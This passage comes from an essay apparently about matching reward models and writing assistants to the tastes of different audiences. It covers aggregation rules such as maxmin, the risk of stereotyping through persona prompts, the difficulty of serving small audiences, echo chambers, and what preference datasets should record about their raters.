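Averaging over all readers picks x, which B hates. Weighting the audiences equally picks y, which most readers dislike. The maxmin rule picks z, which nobody dislikes or loves. A humour magazine might well prefer x or y. Like the Borda count, the maxmin rule can favour bland writing, and it does so whenever the distinctive options divide the audience.

If the developer can tell which audience a reader belongs to, none of these compromises is necessary. Readers in A can get x, which they rate 9, and readers in B can get y, which they rate 10.

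The maxmin rule also has a technical problem, because it compares one audience's score with another's. This works for ratings on a shared scale if a given rating means roughly the same to both audiences, but it does not work for Bradley–Terry rewards. Adding 6 to all of B's rewards would not change any prediction about B's choices, but B's scores would become 7, 16 and 12, and the rule would pick x. A developer has to set a common starting point before applying the rule, for example by measuring how much each audience prefers a text to the original model's output.

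### Stereotypes, small audiences and familiar tastes

Describing an audience to a model can produce a caricature of that audience. Yu and colleagues warn that a model may imitate what outsiders believe about a group instead of how its members think. All their life stories are in English, so the stories may represent other cultures poorly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) questions whether persona prompts capture the variety within a group or only trigger superficial associations. In Elle's tests, demographic prompts made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped statements and one less likely.

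A novelist's assistant might then give every older reader a cosy mystery. Demographic labels make this worse, because Higashi's data on paintings suggest that age and sex are weak predictors of what a person likes. Labeling people by a community they chose to join is probably safer, but Kumar and colleagues had only the total votes for each comment, so they had to treat everyone in a subreddit as sharing the same taste. Members who disagree with the majority of their subreddit are still outvoted.

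Small audiences are hard to serve with any of these methods. Lin and Wei found that models predicted the preferences of small subreddits less accurately than those of popular ones, presumably because the models were trained on less of their writing. Reweighting can't make up for missing voters, and neither can the maxmin rule, since it first needs a reliable reward for each group. A poetry magazine with 500 subscribers might do better to collect a few hundred votes from them and use those votes to adjust a model trained on a larger, similar readership.

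Even if a model can be matched to its audience, one objection is that readers would get only what they already like. Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues both warn of echo chambers, mainly with politics in mind. The problem is milder in fiction. People sometimes come to love a kind of book they would have voted against, and votes on short texts can't predict that.

A developer could reserve some of the output for texts outside the audience's usual range and see how readers respond. Kumar and colleagues recommend combining community labels with controls that users can see and change. For a writing assistant, that might simply mean letting users turn off the setting that favours their usual community's taste.

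### What a dataset would have to record

To measure audience bias, a developer would need documentation that covers:

- an anonymous code for the person who cast each vote
- how the raters were recruited, and which audience each belongs to
- what they usually read, and how familiar they are with the form
- which texts someone removed before the vote, and why
- each rater's original answer, including ties, with the date and the order of the texts
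- votes by members of the intended audience on some of the same texts

Researchers can use the raters' codes to check whether a few people cast most of the votes, calculate agreement between raters, or sort them into groups. The PRISM dataset records nine characteristics of its raters, including age, education, religion and region. That is unusually thorough, but none of the nine is about what the raters read.

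How raters record their preferences also matters. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts PRISM, whose raters scored answers from 1 to 100, with Community Alignment, whose raters chose one favourite out of four. Scores for four answers can give six ranked pairs, each with a margin. A single favourite gives only three pairs, with no record of how the rater would have ordered the other answers.

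Developers often simplify votes further before training, and a dataset's documentation should explain how. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes work on tuning an image generator to a community's preferences, is a useful example. Its raters judged images on several criteria and could answer that they had no preference, but DPO needs one winner per pair. The dissertation treats converting these judgments into single winners as a step to document, and treats the neutral answers as a result in their own right. In a humour dataset, a high share of neutral answers might mean that both jokes were bad, which a list of winners would not show.

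The last item on the list is the most expensive and the hardest to do without, but it need not be large. If the original raters and the intended audience each provided 1,000 independent votes on the same pairs, the difference in a model's accuracy between the two groups would have a standard error of about two points, assuming the model is about 65% accurate. A five-point drop would be fairly clear, though lower agreement among the intended readers could also cause it.
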